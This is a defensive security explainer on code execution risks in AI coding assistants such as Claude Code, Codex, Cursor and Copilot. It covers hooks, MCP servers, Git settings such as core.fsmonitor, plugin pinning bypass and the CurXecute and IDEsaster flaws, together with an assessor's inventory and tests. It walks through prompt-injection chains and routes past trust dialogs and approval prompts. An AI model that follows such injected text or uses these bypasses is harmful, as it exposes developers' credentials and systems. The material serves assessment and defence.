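# Code execution and related security risks in AI coding assistants: how they are triggered, what they reach and how severity is judged

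## Listing what the assistant can run and reach

An AI coding assistant is a program in which a language model reads a project, edits files and runs commands for a developer, in an editor or a terminal. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot and Cursor. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) dates the current kind to 2024. From 2020 to 2022 the tools mostly completed code as the developer typed, and for the next two years they mostly answered questions in a chat window. In both periods the developer decided what went into the project and ran the code, whereas today's assistants run it themselves.

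AI coding assistants run code on machines that hold source code, keys to cloud accounts and tokens for publishing software. An outsider who can influence the assistant through a hostile project or web page may be able to reach those things too. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites CVEs (public identifiers for known software vulnerabilities) in Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf and Zed, so the problem is not limited to one vendor. Anyone judging such a tool, or somebody else's assessment of it, first needs to know what it can run and reach.

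### The working loop

The language model only takes in and produces text, and an ordinary program around it carries out actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The program assembles a text from the user's request, a description of the working folder and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the program runs it, adds the output to the end of the text and sends the full text back to the model. This repeats until the model replies with a message and no tool call. A single user request could lead to hundreds of tool calls.

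In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a developer types "fix the failing tests". Claude Code might then run the test suite, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The developer picked none of the commands. Running the tests also runs whatever code the test files contain, so the effects of even a routine command depend on the contents of the project.

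Everything the program reads, from error messages to documentation, joins the same text as the developer's request. This makes prompt injection possible, in which the model treats text in a file, web page or message as an instruction although the user did not write it. Liu and colleagues call the cause architectural, because no structural boundary separates trusted instructions from untrusted content. Codex does attach roles such as "developer" and "user" to messages, but these are much weaker than a structural boundary because, as Bolin explains, a role indicates how much weight the content should have.

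### Settings, helpers and questions

Project configuration means the settings files inside a project that the assistant reads when someone opens it. In one example from Anthropic, the settings let Claude Code run a project's tests without asking and forbid it to read the files where developers tend to keep passwords. Anthropic's *Settings reference* lists four places for settings: the user's own file, the project's file, a local file for one user in one project, and whatever the organisation deploys. The project's file deserves the most suspicion because it is shared along with the code, so anyone who can get a change into the repository (the shared store of the project's code and its history) can change settings for everybody who works on the project.

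A hook is a command that a coding assistant runs automatically at a set moment. Anthropic suggests using one to install a project's dependencies, the outside software it needs, at the start of a session. Hooks run without the model's involvement or a prior tool call, so even a model that resists every trick cannot protect against a bad hook.

An MCP server is a program that connects an assistant to other tools and data through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. Bolin's example is a server that fetches weather forecasts. An assessor can learn little about a server's reach from its subject. *TrustFall*, an analysis by the security company Adversa AI, reports that a server Claude Code starts on the developer's machine is an ordinary process with the user's full privileges. A weather server could therefore read the user's documents if someone wrote it to do so.

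Users can grant or refuse permission at two points. The first is the trust dialog, which asks whether they trust a project's folder when they first open it. In Snowflake's CoCo Desktop, hooks, MCP servers and file access stay disabled until the user says yes, according to the company's *Security*. The second is the approval prompt, which appears during a session and asks whether the assistant may take a particular action. Anthropic explains that Claude Code, in Manual mode, asks before running a project's tests but lists files without asking.

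However, interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code now start in Auto mode instead of Manual mode. In Auto mode, a separate model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. An assessor therefore can't assume that a person reads each command, because the team may never have chosen Manual mode.

A continuous integration (CI) runner is a machine that automatically builds and tests code when someone proposes a change, and there may be nobody present to approve what an assistant does on it. If a contributor offers to correct one line, the runner downloads the changed project and runs its tests, and some teams also have it start an assistant to review the change. Anthropic notes that Claude Code skips the trust check when it runs non-interactively. For the same situation, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists a combination of settings in which Codex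 never asks for approval and can only read files. The read-only limit removes most of what Codex could otherwise do without approval. Without such a limit, an assistant that never asks for approval can act on a stranger's project with no one watching.

### What a started program inherits

When one program starts another, the new program normally runs under the same user account and receives a copy of the same environment variables. These are named values that hold settings, and developers often store keys in them for their tools to use. A command that the assistant starts therefore has the developer's privileges, so it can open the files the developer can open and use the keys in those variables. Anthropic describes Claude Code's reach in the terminal as "Any command you could run".

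In Manual mode, Claude Code asks for permission before its own file tools go outside the folder where it started. Anthropic points out that a shell command the user approves can still write anywhere the user's account can. For example, if the user approves a command to run the tests, the program that runs has access to the whole home folder.

Makers of coding assistants can limit the environment variables that the assistant passes to the processes it starts. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes a setting, off by default, that strips credentials from what commands, hooks and local MCP servers receive, while the main program keeps the key it needs to call the model. Codex used to pass only a small core of variables to the commands it started, which OpenAI said was to avoid leaking credentials. In August 2025, Bolin (2025) changed the default to the full environment, commenting that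 the narrow default had been "too clever" and that users could choose the variables themselves when they start Codex. The full environment is convenient because many build scripts need those variables to work. Defaults like these change from version to version, so an assessor should check the installed version.

A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. A simple one lets the test suite write inside the project folder but blocks it from connecting to the internet. Programs that start inside the sandbox inherit its limits, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists the version-control program git, package managers and test runners as examples. Approval determines whether an action happens, while the sandbox determines what a command can reach once it is running, a distinction that Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* also draws.

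Sandboxes vary a lot in what they cover. By default, Codex runs local commands in a sandbox that limits writing to the active project and blocks network access. But Bolin notes that this sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. Claude Code's built-in sandbox similarly restricts only shell commands and the programs they start, while the assistant's file tools, hooks and MCP servers still run directly on the developer's machine. A team that wants all of these inside one boundary has to run the whole assistant in a wider sandbox, a container or a virtual machine.

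The default limits on reading are loose too. In May 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Code's sandbox by default allowed writes only in the project folder, but reads anywhere on the computer except certain denied folders. A sandboxed test script could therefore read a cloud key in the home folder, and only the network limits would keep it from sending the key away. Anthropic argues for having both kinds of limit because a hijacked assistant could send out private keys if there were no network limits, and could tamper with the system until it regained network access if there were no file limits.

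### Five types of risk

An outsider can misuse this access in several ways, and it helps to have fixed names for them.

- Remote code execution: an outsider's commands run on someone else's machine, here with the developer's own privileges.
- Consent bypass: an action runs without the user's approval, or with an approval that did not describe the action.
- Credential exposure: a key, token or password reaches someone who should not have it.
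- Workflow manipulation: an outsider changes what an automated development process does, such as building, testing or publishing software.
- Resource misuse: an outsider uses up or spends the victim's API credit, storage or computing.

One type of risk often leads to another. Suppose a developer opens a project that contains a hostile hook. The outsider's code runs on the laptop and reads the developer's model API key, the secret that identifies a customer to the company that runs the model and bills for its use. The outsider then uses the key to open the team's shared cloud storage. Remote code execution has led to credential exposure, and it also leads to resource misuse if the outsider runs the model at the team's expense. The security company Check Point described how this sequence could happen through flaws in Claude Code that Anthropic has since fixed. The sequence can also start with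 credential exposure, without any code running, if a developer pastes a key into a public discussion.

One flaw can belong to several types at once. If the hook ran before the developer had answered the trust dialog, the flaw is a consent bypass as well as remote code execution. Maloyan and Namiot, who classify attacks by how they arrive, what form they take and how they spread, also warn that a single attack may span several categories. Recording only the worst label is not enough, because the labels call for different repairs. Making the hook wait for an answer deals with the consent problem but leaves the key where the next piece of hostile code can read it.

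### The inventory

The assessor first makes a table with four columns: what content comes in, what can run, which credentials are readable, and which outside systems those credentials open. Each row describes one situation, such as a laptop during a working session. An outsider can use a piece of text or code to reach the team's cloud account through the assistant only if the row has an entry in all four columns.

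The content column is usually longer than people expect. Liu and colleagues group the sources into project files, material developers share with one another (rule files and "skills", which are ready-made instructions for an assistant), and connected services and web pages. File names also belong on the list, because Windsurf once copied them into the text it sent to its model. MCP servers need a separate check, because a review of the project's server file can miss some. Claude Code keeps a project's servers in one file, but Anthropic warns that a session can also load others from the user's own settings, online connectors and plugins.

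The "what can run" column lists hooks, MCP servers, shell commands and the project's own tests and build scripts. The assessor should note whether a sandbox covers each one. Actions that need approval still belong in the column, because the inventory covers what is possible, and approval prompts only affect how likely an action is.

The easiest way to list the credentials within reach is to check what a command started by the assistant can read. Such a command can read its environment variables and the files in the home folder, and it may also be able to read the assistant's own stored data. On Linux, Claude Code keeps its keys in a file that only the user's account can read, but this does not stop a command running under that account. Anthropic states that Claude Code also saves session records, including each message and tool result, as plain text on the developer's machine, so a key that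 a command once printed may still be there.

To fill in the last column, the assessor has to look beyond the laptop and check with each provider what each key permits. Damage done with these keys is harder to undo. Claude Code can restore files it edited, but its checkpoints do not cover databases, deployments or other remote systems.

In this invented example, a team of five developers runs a booking website on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, and keeps the code in a public GitHub repository. Each laptop holds an AWS key in a file in the home folder, and a model API key and a GitHub token in environment variables. The model API keys all belong to one cloud workspace, which gives them shared online storage and settings. This workspace is separate from the project folder on each developer's machine. One CI runner tests proposed changes, has the assistant review them and publishes new versions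 of the site. For these jobs, it holds an AWS key, a model API key and a GitHub token. The developers also use an MCP server that lets the assistant read the public bug reports. Nobody has turned on a sandbox or the setting that strips credentials.

| What content comes in | What can run | Which credentials are readable | Which outside systems those credentials open |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Laptop, on opening a project: the project configuration | Hooks and MCP servers | AWS key, model API key, GitHub token | AWS account with the site and customer data; cloud workspace and API credit; code repository |
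| Laptop, during a session: source files, shared rule files, bug reports, web pages, output of commands | Any command the developer could run, including the project's tests and build scripts | The same three, plus any secret left in saved session records | The same three, plus whatever the leftover secrets open |
| CI runner: proposed changes, including those from strangers | Build scripts, tests and the assistant, with nobody present to approve | The runner's own AWS key, model API key and GitHub token | The same three, with the power to publish a new version of the site |

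Five laptops and a runner hold three credentials each, so the list has eighteen credentials for three outside systems. Six of these credentials give access to the cloud workspace, so its files are only as safe as the least protected of the six machines. A developer who never opens a suspicious project can still lose work there because a colleague opened one.

The rows to check first in the table are bug reports and proposed changes to a public repository, because strangers can write both and the other three columns are full. Turning on Claude Code's built-in sandbox, with the defaults that Anthropic described in May, would stop shell commands on the laptops from writing outside the project folder or contacting new addresses without permission. But those commands could still read the AWS key in the home folder, and the hooks and the MCP server would run as before.

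## Checking what runs when a project is opened

The first row of the booking team's inventory was a laptop on which a developer opens a project. Before the model reads anything or requests a tool call, the program around it loads the project configuration, starts helper programs and runs Git, the version-control program, to find out which branch the project is on. If the project can determine what any of these steps runs, an outsider gets remote code execution without having to manipulate the model.

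Flaws of this kind are easier to test for than prompt injection, because a program that runs whatever command it finds in a settings file does so every time, while a model may refuse a hostile instruction one day and follow it the next. A test on the installed version therefore gives a fairly definite answer.

Attackers can easily get a hostile project onto a developer's machine. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), they can pose as a recruiter who sets a coding exercise, as somebody who wants help with a bug in open-source code, or as a vendor with a sample app to try. In a campaign that Microsoft calls Contagious Interview, fake recruiters persuaded developers to clone and trust malicious projects, and the editor Visual Studio Code then ran tasks from those projects. A hostile settings file can also arrive in a proposed change that contains useful code,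 or from a colleague whose account an outsider has taken over. Reviewers tend to regard settings as metadata and read them less carefully than code, according to *Caught in the Hook* by Donenfeld and Vanunu of Check Point (2026).

### Hooks and other project settings

Donenfeld and Vanunu tested Claude Code in the summer of 2025, when hooks were a new feature. They gave a test project a hook that would open the calculator when a session started, and ran Claude Code in the project's folder. The trust dialog covered reading files and the possibility that Claude Code would execute files "with your permission". Claude Code normally asked before each shell command, so they expected a second prompt for the hook. They chose "Yes, proceed" and the calculator opened at once. The session otherwise looked normal, and the hook could have run any other command just as quietly.

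They reported this to Anthropic on 21 July 2025, and Anthropic finished the fix on 26 August. Wiz's entry for the advisory, *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6*, lists versions before 1.0.87 as affected. The fix made the warning clearer, because the old text did not properly document that answering yes would let Claude Code execute files in the folder without asking again, according to GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025).

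Hooks therefore still run once the user accepts the trust dialog. An assessor who repeats the calculator test on a later version should expect the same result and record it as intended behaviour, not a missing patch. Adversa AI reports Anthropic's position that accepting the dialog is consent to the full project configuration. Users may not understand it that way, but the inventory should treat every trusted project as able to run code.

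The warning also does little about hooks added after the user has answered the trust dialog. Datadog Security Labs mentions three malicious packages on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, that installed session-start hooks for Claude Code. Those hooks ran whenever a developer reopened the affected project. A developer who read the settings file only once, before the first session, would have missed them.

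Codex, by contrast, requires a second decision just for hooks. Since version 0.122.0, it has not loaded hooks from untrusted projects. Since version 0.129.0, it has also computed a hash (a short fingerprint) of each hook's definition and skipped the hook until the user has reviewed that exact definition. Version 0.131.0 added a full review screen at startup. Hooks that an organisation deploys through managed settings are exempt.

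This improves on a single approval for everything, but the fingerprint covers only the hook's definition. If the definition is "run the setup script in this project" and an outsider later changes the script, the definition stays the same and nothing prompts Codex to ask again. The reviewer therefore has to read the script too, and reread it whenever it changes.

A project can also run code without declaring a hook. Datadog Security Labs found one way to do this in Codex and another in Claude Code. Both work after the user trusts the project and before the first prompt. In Codex, the project configuration can define a local MCP server, which Codex starts without the hook review. In Claude Code, the project's settings can change environment variables, including PATH, which lists the folders where the system looks for programs. Claude Code calls Git by its short name during startup, so a project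 could put its own folder first in that list and have Claude Code run a false program called "git". The false program can pass each request on to the real Git, so the developer would notice nothing.

Blocking that one variable would leave others that affect Python, Node.js or the shell, and any program can give a variable its own meaning. Datadog Security Labs conclude that a list of forbidden names will always be incomplete, and advise developers to treat trusting a project like running its setup script. That seems right, at least for the tools they tested. Searching the settings for the word "hooks" checks only one of the many ways a project can run code.

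All of this happens after the user says yes. Code that runs before the user answers is worse, because it also exposes developers who would have said no. Claude Code has had several flaws of this kind. In *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, a report for the security company Sonar, Nizry found that Claude Code ran some hooks before the trust dialog, as well as a script, named in a setting, that fetches the user's API key. Anthropic fixed both flaws in version 2.0.71. In the second flaw that Check Point reported, MCP servers also started before the user could consent.

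The problem then recurred in Claude Code's handling of Git worktrees, which are extra working copies of a repository. Each worktree contains a small file that points to where the shared data lives. Claude Code used that file to decide whether it already trusted a folder but didn't check the file's contents, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-40068*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database. A hostile project could point to a folder the victim had already trusted, and Claude Code would skip the dialog and run the project's hooks immediately. The attacker had to know or guess the path of a trusted folder, which makes the attack harder, though many developers keep their projects in predictable places. The flaw affected versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83, and Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.84.

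### Commands in Git's settings

Git stores a project's history and a local settings file in a hidden folder called .git. One of the settings, core.fsmonitor, is meant to make Git faster in large projects. It specifies a command that Git runs to find out which files have changed. Git runs this command whenever it refreshes its index, the internal list of files it tracks. The everyday commands for showing a project's status and its recent changes both refresh the index.

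Coding assistants run those same commands in the background to learn which branch is checked out and what has changed. If the settings file came from an outsider, Git then runs the outsider's command with the developer's privileges, even though the developer has typed nothing and may not know that Git has run.

On 1 September 2026, Manifold Security published eight flaws of this kind in seven command-line assistants, under the name GitSpawn. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026), the command runs outside the assistant's sandbox and without an approval prompt. This happens because the sandbox and the approval prompt apply to commands that the model requests, while here the surrounding program starts Git for its own purposes.

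Whether the outsider's setting reaches the developer's machine depends on how the project arrives. When a developer clones a repository, Git copies the files and the history but writes a new settings file on the receiving machine, so the outsider's setting isn't copied. Sharing the project through a zip archive, shared drive, sync folder or USB stick copies the whole .git folder, including that setting. Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack* points out that colleagues and consultants often share files in these ways.

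In the booking team's case, this attack could not arrive through a stranger's proposed change on GitHub, but it could arrive in a contractor's zip file containing a half-finished payment page if the contractor was dishonest or had a compromised laptop. GitSpawn is therefore narrower than the hooks problem, because an ordinary clone does copy the hooks in the project's settings. A team that only ever clones faces little risk from these Git settings, but it still has to check everything in the project configuration.

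The Hacker News lists the following results, with each tool's status when Manifold published.

| Assistant | When the command ran | Status on 1 September 2026 |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Claude Code, startup | Before the user accepted the trust dialog | Confirmed in 2.1.193, fixed by 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, "ultrareview" command | When that command ran | Still open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex | During background Git calls | Command-line versions 0.102.0 to 0.130.0 affected, fixed in 0.131.0; separate fixes for the desktop apps |
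| Cursor | During background Git calls | Fixed, but with no version number in the list |
| goose | When the user ran its review command | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Hermes Agent | Before the user accepted the trust dialog | Open in 0.21.0 |
| Qwen Code | Before the user had signed in | Open in 0.22.3 |
| Grok Build | On the first keystroke | Open in 1.0.13 |

OpenAI published three CVEs for Codex on the same day and credited three unrelated research groups. One of them, CVE-2026-19592, describes a helper that runs outside the command sandbox and can read, change or delete the user's files. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) notes that five of Manifold's eight reports duplicated earlier ones. If that many people found the flaw independently, it is not hard to find, and an assessor should assume attackers could find it too.

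The Hacker News lists fixes for Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build as pending. A team that uses one of these tools should not use it to open projects received as files until the team has confirmed a fix. The results in the table are three months old and new versions come out often, so the team can confirm a fix only by checking the version it has installed.

Manifold recommends that people who receive a project as files read the Git settings file before starting an assistant, because any setting that names a program can cause it to run. It advises toolmakers to switch off the dangerous setting in every background call to Git. The security vendor grith tested this second approach with one hostile setting on Git 2.43.0. The setting's command ran under plain Git and also with a protection that Git introduced in 2022. People often cite that protection as the solution, but it deals with a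 different trick, in which a second repository is hidden among a project's files. The command did not run when grith blanked the setting for the call.

Git also has hooks, which are scripts it runs at set moments, such as just before it records a change. In Cursor's flaw CVE-2026-26268, the agent performs a Git operation in a hostile project and Git runs the hook with the developer's full privileges. Cursor neither shows the user the hook's contents nor asks about them. The model plays some part because it requests the Git operation, but a rules file in the project can tell it which operation to perform. The hook's contents never pass through the model, so it can't reject them. Developers have known for years that Git hooks can be dangerous. Assistants add to the danger because they run Git far more often than a person would, often with nobody watching.

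### A startup fix that did not last

The flaw in the Git setting was already known when Manifold published it. Nizry points out that the same setting let attackers get past the trust dialog in Visual Studio Code before version 1.63.1 (CVE-2021-43891) and in the JetBrains editors before 2021.3.1 (CVE-2022-24346). Several makers of coding assistants repeated the mistake despite this published example.

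In Claude Code, the mistake also recurred after a fix. Version 2.0.34, which Anthropic shipped on 5 November 2025, stopped running Git's status command before the user had answered the trust dialog. Nizry then found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before the answer. None was obviously dangerous. Nizry tried a setting that names a program for displaying long output, but it failed because Claude Code does not give Git an interactive terminal. Settings for comparing files also failed, because Git's history command ignores them unless the caller asks for them. Nizry eventually succeeded with Git's signature checking, which can run an outside program named in the project's settings.

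Anthropic had patched this as well by 16 December 2025, in version 2.0.71. Manifold later found the original startup behaviour again in version 2.1.193, which Anthropic shipped on 25 June 2026, less than eight months after the first fix. It was gone by 2.1.196. The public accounts do not explain how it came back. Somebody may have added a background Git call, or moved one earlier, without knowing that its place in the startup sequence was a security measure.

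Programs other than Git can also cause this. GitLab's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) describes a flaw from November 2025 in which Claude Code, on machines with the JavaScript package manager Yarn, ran Yarn during startup to get its version number. Yarn reads its configuration from the project folder, and that configuration can load plugins or specify a different copy of Yarn to run. Even a version check could therefore run the project's code before the trust dialog.

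Toolmakers can repair this class of flaw in two ways, each with a gap. The first, which Nizry recommends, is to postpone every such call until the user approves the project. This covers settings nobody has thought of yet, but it depends on every later version keeping the same order, and it doesn't protect a developer who approves a hostile project. The second is to neutralise dangerous settings on each call. This still works after approval, but only for the settings on the toolmaker's list, and only if no call is missed. The goose review command overrode only one Git setting, a harmless one that controls how file names appear, and left the rest as the project had them. According to grith, Claude Code now blanks core.fsmonitor on every call, but this seems inconsistent with Manifold's observation that the ultrareview path ran the command in version 2.1.252.

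A careful toolmaker would do both, and add an automatic test that fails if anything from the project runs before the user gives permission. An assessor can ask the vendor whether such a test exists, because without one, a fix in one version is weak evidence that the next version will still have it.

Claude Code appears in this history more often than any other tool, perhaps only because more researchers have examined it. Three of the other tools that Manifold retested had no fix.

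### Plugins that differ from the reviewed version

A plugin is an add-on for a coding assistant. It normally comes from a marketplace, which is a public or company-run list of plugins. Once installed, a plugin has the same access as the assistant, and its owner can change the code later. This makes plugins attractive to attackers, especially plugins that many people already use.

Marketplaces deal with that by pinning. Somebody reviews one version of the plugin, and the marketplace records its commit hash, a 40-character string that Git calculates from that version's contents and history. Every assistant that installs the plugin should then get the reviewed version.

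On 17 September 2026 three researchers published a flaw in this arrangement that affected Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. According to AIR Security's *Plugin4Shell*, the assistants requested the pinned version from Git but never checked that they had received it. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, explains that Git allows a branch (a named line of development) to have almost any name, including one that looks like a commit hash. When a name could mean either a branch or a commit, Git picks the branch. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could use this to deliver different code while the assistant reported a clean install of the pinned version. In a variant of the flaw, Gemini CLI fetched the right version but switched to a different one before writing any files to disk.

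The repair takes one line of code: after fetching the plugin, compare the hash of what is actually there with the pin, and stop if they differ. By 21 September the vendors had responded as follows:

- Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179.
- OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0.
- Microsoft had not released a fix for GitHub Copilot.
- Google will not fix Gemini CLI, because it is retiring the product.

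AIR Security calls this a zero-click attack and says millions of agents are vulnerable, but the victim must already have the plugin and the attacker must control its repository. Sakis (2026) adds in *Plugin4Shell* that the attack needs no click when automatic updates are on, which implies that someone must otherwise start an installation or update. AIR Security also concedes that some hosts reject branch names that look like hashes, and that in practice a marketplace would have to restrict itself to GitHub to rely on this. A plugin on GitHub is therefore not exposed to the branch trick, but rejecting these names does not prevent the variant in Gemini CLI.

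AIR Security sells its own plugin marketplace, so it has a commercial interest in alarming people about others. Still, an attacker could plausibly gain the required control of a plugin's repository. The company earlier counted 925 skills that attackers could hijack through their repositories, with 134,000 agents affected.

Until Microsoft releases a fix, a team that uses Copilot can turn off automatic updates and install only plugins hosted on GitHub. A team that uses Gemini CLI should remove its plugins or move to a product that still gets security fixes. Updating Claude Code or Codex fixes this flaw, but an assessor should check which version fixes each flaw. For example, Claude Code 2.1.193 had the plugin fix but still ran a hostile Git setting before the trust dialog.

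### Testing an installed version

Checking version numbers only finds published flaws. To find others, the assessor can record, as Nizry did, which files the assistant reads and which programs it starts before anyone answers the trust dialog. This requires an ordinary project, a tool that logs new processes and a disposable machine with no real credentials on it. The assessor starts the assistant, leaves the dialog unanswered for a minute and reads the log.

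The assessor should check whether each program in the log takes any settings from the project folder, as Git, Yarn and many other developer tools do. If such a program starts before the developer answers the trust question, the assessor should ask the vendor which of those settings the assistant neutralises, and treat the assistant as unsafe for unknown projects until the vendor gives a convincing reply. A second recording, from when the developer answers yes until the first prompt, shows what a developer accepts by trusting a folder. Both recordings are worth repeating after major updates, because the startup flaw returned.

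The log from an ordinary project shows which programs start, but a particular project may contain settings that make those programs behave differently. Datadog Security Labs published a text search of the settings folders of Claude Code, Codex and Visual Studio Code for words that often lead to commands. They warn that a match is only a place to investigate, and that finding no matches doesn't prove a project safe. They recommend opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, even if the review finds nothing.

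| Trigger | User action needed | Before the trust dialog? | How to check |
| :-- | :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Hook in the project's settings | Trusting the folder; in Codex, also approving the hook | No by design, but yes in some Claude Code versions before 2.0.71 and in 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 | Read the hooks and every script they call, again after updates and after installing packages |
| Local MCP server in the project configuration | Trusting the folder, in Codex | No in Codex; yes in Claude Code before Anthropic's fix of September 2025 | List the servers the project defines and read the command that starts each one |
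| Environment variables in the project's settings | Trusting the folder | No | Look for any variable the project sets, above all the list of program folders |
| Command in Git's settings file | Opening a folder that arrived as files; in some tools, a keystroke or a review command | Yes in Claude Code 2.1.193 and in Hermes Agent | Read the Git settings file before starting the assistant; compare the installed version with the fixed one |
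| Git hook, in Cursor | A request that leads the agent to perform a Git operation | No, it happens during the session | Look for Git hooks in the project and for rules files that ask for Git operations |
| Another program that starts with the assistant, such as Yarn | Opening the folder | Yes in Claude Code before the fix of November 2025 | Record the processes that start while the dialog is unanswered |
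| Plugin that differs from its pin | None if automatic updates are on; otherwise an installation or update | The dialog does not apply, because it covers folders | Compare the hash of the installed plugin with the pin; check the assistant's version and where the plugin is hosted |

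## Checking what outside text can make the assistant do

An assistant that runs nothing from a project at startup can still run an outsider's command later, because its model reads text that outsiders wrote. The second row of the booking team's inventory, a laptop during a session, covers this case. An assessor has to find out how often the model follows instructions in such text and what the surrounding program then lets it do.

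### From a sentence to a command

The program around the model puts everything it reads into the same text as the developer's request. The model processes this text as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces such as a word, part of a word or a bracket, and uses the whole sequence to calculate which token is likely to come next. Any token can affect the result, regardless of who wrote it.

Databases had a similar weakness. Websites used to paste whatever a visitor typed into a database query, so a visitor could type something that the database would run as a command. Programmers solved this by sending the query and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model can't work that way, because it has to interpret a text to use it. If a bug report says that an error appears when the tests run with an empty basket, the developer wants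 the assistant to run them that way. A hostile sentence in the same report looks much the same and differs only in its purpose. Role labels like those in Codex do not prevent this, because the model has only learned to give some text less weight.

For the booking team, an attack would go like this:

1. A stranger files a bug report that contains a plausible complaint and also a request meant for the assistant.
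2. A developer asks the assistant to go through the new reports. The MCP server fetches them, and the program adds their text to the sequence.
3. The model treats the stranger's request as part of the job and replies with a tool call.
4. The program checks whether that kind of call needs approval. If it doesn't, the developer sees no question.
5. The program carries out the call with the developer's privileges.

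The attack fails if any of these steps fails. Research on models is mostly about step 3, while most fixes vendors have shipped are in steps 4 and 5.

The tool call can be a shell command, in which case the model runs the outsider's code directly. It can also edit a settings file that another program then reads and acts on. This indirect route matters because several assistants restricted terminal commands but let the model write files freely.

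### Settings files that other programs obey

Cursor had a flaw of this kind until the summer of 2025. The security company Aim Labs found it and named it CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135). *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes the company's demonstration. Cursor had access to the chat service Slack through an MCP server, and an outsider posted a message in a public channel. When Cursor fetched the message, its text led the model to "improve" the file that lists Cursor's MCP servers by adding the outsider's command as a new server. Cursor started any newly added server at once, so the command ran. The developer could reject the suggested edit, but only after Cursor had written it to disk and started the command.

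The official record, GCVE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), gives a more specific cause. Cursor required approval to edit an existing file whose name starts with a dot, as many settings files' names do, but not to create a new one, so projects that had no MCP file yet were exposed. Abu refers to the MCP file in the user's home folder and to a fix in version 1.3, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 29 July 2025. The record instead refers to the file inside the project and lists every version before 1.3.9 as affected. An assessor should go by the later version, 1.3.9.

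Aim Labs reported the flaw on 7 July, and Cursor had merged a patch by the next day.

GitHub Copilot had a related flaw in Visual Studio Code, according to *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red. Copilot could edit project files and save the changes straight to disk without approval. One of those files could hold a setting that switched off every approval prompt. Text in a source file, web page or tool result could therefore lead the model to change the setting and then run shell commands. The setting was experimental but present in ordinary copies of the editor. The researcher reported the flaw to Microsoft on 29 June 2025, and at least one other researcher reported it independently. Microsoft was already tracking the issue and fixed it in August.

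Two CVE numbers linked to Copilot are easy to confuse. The settings flaw is CVE-2025-53773, whose official record, MITRE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), links to the blog post. CVE-2025-62222 is a different flaw, from November 2025. According to GCVE's *Agentic AI and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025), exploiting it requires a hostile GitHub issue and a user who turns on a particular mode for that issue.

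The CVE record for the settings flaw lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, in versions from 17.14.0 up to but not including 17.14.12. The blog's demonstration used Visual Studio Code, which is a separate product. A scanner that matches installed software against CVE records could therefore miss an old copy of Visual Studio Code.

### Why old editor features became dangerous

In December 2025 the researcher Ari Marzouk published more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and plug-in assistants under the name IDEsaster (an IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with other tools built in). The Hacker News (2025) reports that 24 have CVEs. The affected products include Cursor, Windsurf, Kiro, GitHub Copilot, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline. Over six months, Marzouk found attacks that worked in some form on every product tested.

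All the attacks have the same three parts. Injected text takes over the model, the model uses a tool that needs no approval, and the tool's output triggers an ordinary editor feature that works as designed. For example, an editor may let a project's settings specify where to find Git or which program checks PHP code for errors. This was reasonable when the developer was the one changing the settings. Now an assistant edits the same files, and a stranger's text can influence what it writes. Marzouk complains that vendors leave the underlying editor out of their threat models and treat its features as "inherently safe because they've been there for years".

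One group of the flaws leaks data without running any command. When some editors open a JSON file (a common format for settings and data), they download a description of its expected contents from an address given in the file. A hijacked assistant can read a secret and then write a JSON file that makes the editor send the secret to the outsider's server. Because the editor makes the request, a rule against network commands would not stop the leak.

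| What the assistant writes | What happens next | Where researchers found it |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| The list of MCP servers | Cursor starts the outsider's command as a server | Cursor before 1.3.9 |
| The setting for approval prompts | Later shell commands run without a question | Copilot before August 2025 |
| A setting that gives a program's location | The editor runs the outsider's program in its place | Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code, Zed, Claude Code |
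| A workspace file that overrides other settings | The editor runs the outsider's code | Copilot, Cursor, Roo Code |
| A JSON file with an outside address | The editor sends data to that address | Cursor, Roo Code, Junie, Copilot, Kiro, Claude Code |

Anthropic responded to the Claude Code items with a security warning. Marzouk lists CVE-2025-53773 under the program-location route, while the blog post describes the approval setting, so the CVE covers at least two attack routes. Embrace The Red mentions other routes, including the editor's task file and the settings of other assistants that share the project folder. A team that uses both Copilot and Claude Code should check whether each can rewrite the other's permissions.

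The routes that run code through settings or workspace files depend on automatic approval of file writes, which was the default inside the project folder. An assessor can easily test for them without injected text, because an assistant that writes a settings file for the developer without asking for approval will also write one for an attacker whose text has taken over the model. The assessor asks the assistant to create each of these files and then to edit it, and notes whether each change reaches the disk before anyone approves it. Creating and editing need separate tests because Cursor treated them differently.

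IDEsaster describes what can happen once the model follows injected instructions. It assumes the injection succeeds and does not measure how often that happens.

### AIShellJack

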